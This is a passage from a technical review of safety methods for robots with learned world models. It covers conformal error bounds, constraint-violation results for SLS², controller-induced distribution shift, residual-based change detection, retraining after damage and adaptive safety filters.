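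Nath and colleagues prove that the encoded states stay in their reachable sets throughout a plan with probability at least 1 − δ, if the errors in operation come from the same source as the held-out ones. The proof treats the effect of an error as linear but omits the margin that SafeMPC adds for this approximation, and it doesn't cover mistakes by the constraint checker. Plans don't have to end in a safe set, so the proof doesn't ensure recursive feasibility.

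### Violations with and without the margin

The safety tests covered three of the four tasks. On Reacher, the arm had to avoid a narrow range of folded positions. On Cube, the gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres, and on Rope, the rope had to clear a bump on the table. Nath and colleagues used 35 random starts and goals per task. Each cell gives the share of runs that violated the constraint, followed by the share that reached the goal without violating it.

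| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 0% / 100% | 5.7% / 94.3% | 0% / 88.6% |
| Same constraints without the error margin | 0% / 97.2% | 69.4% / 27.8% | 30.6% / 61.1% |
| Learned safety filter | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 62.9% / 37.1% |
| Penalty for leaving familiar safe states | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 42.9% / 57.1% |
| No constraints | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 45.7% / 54.3% |

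The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same model and constraint checker. The margin made almost no difference on Reacher but prevented most violations on Cube and all of them on Rope. It also lowered the success rate on Rope, where SLS² reached 88.6% of its goals while the planner with no constraints reached all of them.

Zero violations in 35 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%. Nath and colleagues set α to 0.4 for Rope, so the formal guarantee is much weaker. Even if the guarantee applies to a whole plan rather than a single step, it allows four plans in ten to leave their reachable sets.

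SLS² took 0.36 seconds per decision on Cube and 0.65 seconds on Rope, too slow for the 20 steps per second at which both tasks were recorded. Nath and colleagues also had two real robot arms move a rope using only camera images, but with the ordinary planner and no safety constraints.

### When the bound changes the controller

All these tests used separate episodes and a model that had stopped learning. A limit that must hold throughout a long run needs more data, even if nothing changes. Cube had about 49,400 held-out transitions for setting the error limit. With δ = 0.1 and the risk divided equally between steps, that is enough for a finite limit over at most 4,940 steps, or about four minutes. A million steps, or about 14 hours, would take ten million held-out transitions.

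The larger problem is that the agent's choices affect which errors it encounters. A planner with a new margin takes different actions and reaches different states from those in the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an "endogenous distribution shift", because the change comes from the controller.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay above 0. The model predicts that x changes at a rate of u, the action, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. During data collection, the controller always uses u = −0.3, so x rises and the system stays safe. Over two seconds, the 90% limit on the model's error is about 1.34.

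A new controller uses this limit as a safety margin. At x = 0.5, it chooses u = 1.09 to push x further from 0. This actually pushes x towards 0, and the model's error is 2.72, twice the limit. The system leaves the safe region with probability 1. The held-out errors were measured correctly, but they came from a controller that behaved differently.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fix this by changing the controller gradually and adding an allowance for how much the error could grow with each change. If the measured limit is 1.2, the old margin was 1.0, and the error can grow by at most 0.2 times the change in margin, the new margin has to be 1.25. However, each update first requires a new batch of runs from the same distribution of starting states, which an agent without resets can't collect.

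*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead limits how much more likely any behaviour can be under the new policy than under a policy already known to be safe. This avoids estimating the shift from data, which is difficult with many variables, but it requires a safe policy to start from.

SLS² is only partly protected against such shifts. The region of familiar states keeps the planner near the recordings, but if a motor weakens, the robot can stay in that region even though the same command now has a different effect.

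### Detecting a change from prediction error

Unlike the planners with a perfect simulator, an agent with a learned model has to detect a change itself, and it can use the model's errors to do so. Domberg and Schildbach used the errors of a Dreamer world model this way in the experiments that restored a damaged quadruped's walk. Their agent chose its actions with a trained policy instead of planning.

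While the policy acts, the world model predicts the next 15 steps. Once the real outcomes are in, the agent calculates

residual = average over the 15 steps of |predicted value − measured value|

for each state variable, then averages over all the variables. It does the same for the reward. If either average moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, retraining begins.

Suppose the residual is normally 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the upper threshold is 0.55. If a damaged joint raises the error at each step to 1.0, the 15-step average crosses the threshold after four steps, when it reaches 0.56. That takes 0.2 seconds at 20 steps a second. If the damage raises the error only to 0.50, the average never crosses the threshold. Slow wear may also go undetected, because the recent mean rises along with the errors.

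Averaging over variables can also hide a change. If one of 12 equally large errors grows fivefold, the average rises by only a third. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car, which made it slip and sometimes spin in corners. Its reward fell by about 20%, and the error in predicted turning speed rose clearly, but the average observation residual hardly changed.

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, couldn't distinguish some changes from noise in the average error, so they suggested monitoring variables individually or in groups. They also warned that the size of an error doesn't show how dangerous it is. A car can easily correct an error in its forward position, while a similar sideways error may put it off the road. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World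 Models*, add that accurate predictions don't guarantee safety either, because a small error about one obstacle can make the planner choose a path that leads to a collision.

A lower threshold catches more changes but produces more false alarms. If the residuals were independent and normally distributed, one would exceed the upper threshold by chance about every 740 steps, or 37 seconds at 20 steps a second. Real residuals overlap, so alarms would tend to cluster, but a machine that runs for years could still retrain many times when nothing has changed.

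### Minutes of retraining

After an alarm, the robot keeps operating and retrains both its world model and its policy, using only data from after the change because older data may describe dynamics that no longer apply. Retraining ends when the reward, the residuals and several internal training measures have all settled. No single measure is enough, because the policy can appear to have finished learning while the model is still too inaccurate for the policy to improve further.

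| Robot | Change | Time until behaviour stabilised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged Walker, ten runs | One joint's gear ratio halved | Under 10,000 steps (2 minutes) | Slightly less reward, with occasional trips |
| Simulated quadruped, nine runs | One hind leg slowed to a third of its speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) | Stable walking |
| Real model car | Moved from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) | Reward close to simulation after about 40,000 steps |
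| Real model car | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps for the whole adaptation | Slightly slower driving |

The last quadruped run to finish took 17,000 steps. Domberg and Schildbach also show a failed run, in which the measures never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt. Such a run would leave an unattended robot with a policy that doesn't work.

Detection was fast in most of these experiments, so most of the danger came afterwards. The quadruped kept tripping and sometimes fell while it retrained, and the car hit the track boundary. If each step carried a one in 10,000 chance of permanently disabling the robot, 5,000 steps of retraining would carry a 39% chance. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that the agent must make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. They suggest adding an MPC supervisor that blocks dangerous actions, but they haven't tested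 this combination.

They also argue that the right response depends on the robot. An inspection robot with a faulty joint might only need to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, but a rover on another planet has to keep adapting, even if that strains the machine. Their 2025 paper proposed a simpler response, an emergency stop.

### Becoming cautious before retraining

An agent can also use prediction errors to become more careful within a few steps, without first learning a new policy. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this with a safety filter that compares each predicted state with the state inferred from the next image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the most dangerous state. If that state's safety value is too low, a backup policy takes over.

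The radius follows an adaptive form of conformal prediction. With a target of 20% misses, the permitted failure probability falls by 0.04 after each miss (an error larger than the radius) and rises by 0.01 otherwise, so a run of misses quickly widens the radius. After T steps, the share of misses is within 17/T of the target, which means between 18.3% and 21.7% after 1,000 steps. This holds even if the agent changes its own data, but it limits only the long-run share. Misses can still occur right after a change, when they are most dangerous. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius to prevent excessive caution. With the cap, their guarantee again requires new runs to resemble the calibration data.

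They tested the filter on a simulated car that entered a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Prediction error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. They compared it with the filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), which treats states as unsafe when the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ too much. With that filter the car crashed, because all the networks had learned from data without slippery ground and made the same mistake, so their predictions still matched on the patch.

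Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best comparison method. It took about 40 milliseconds per decision, within the arm's limit of 67 milliseconds.

Cao and Bansal say their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. The car had room to turn after the first large error, but a robot that slips at the edge of a drop may have no safe action left by the time its model turns out to be wrong.
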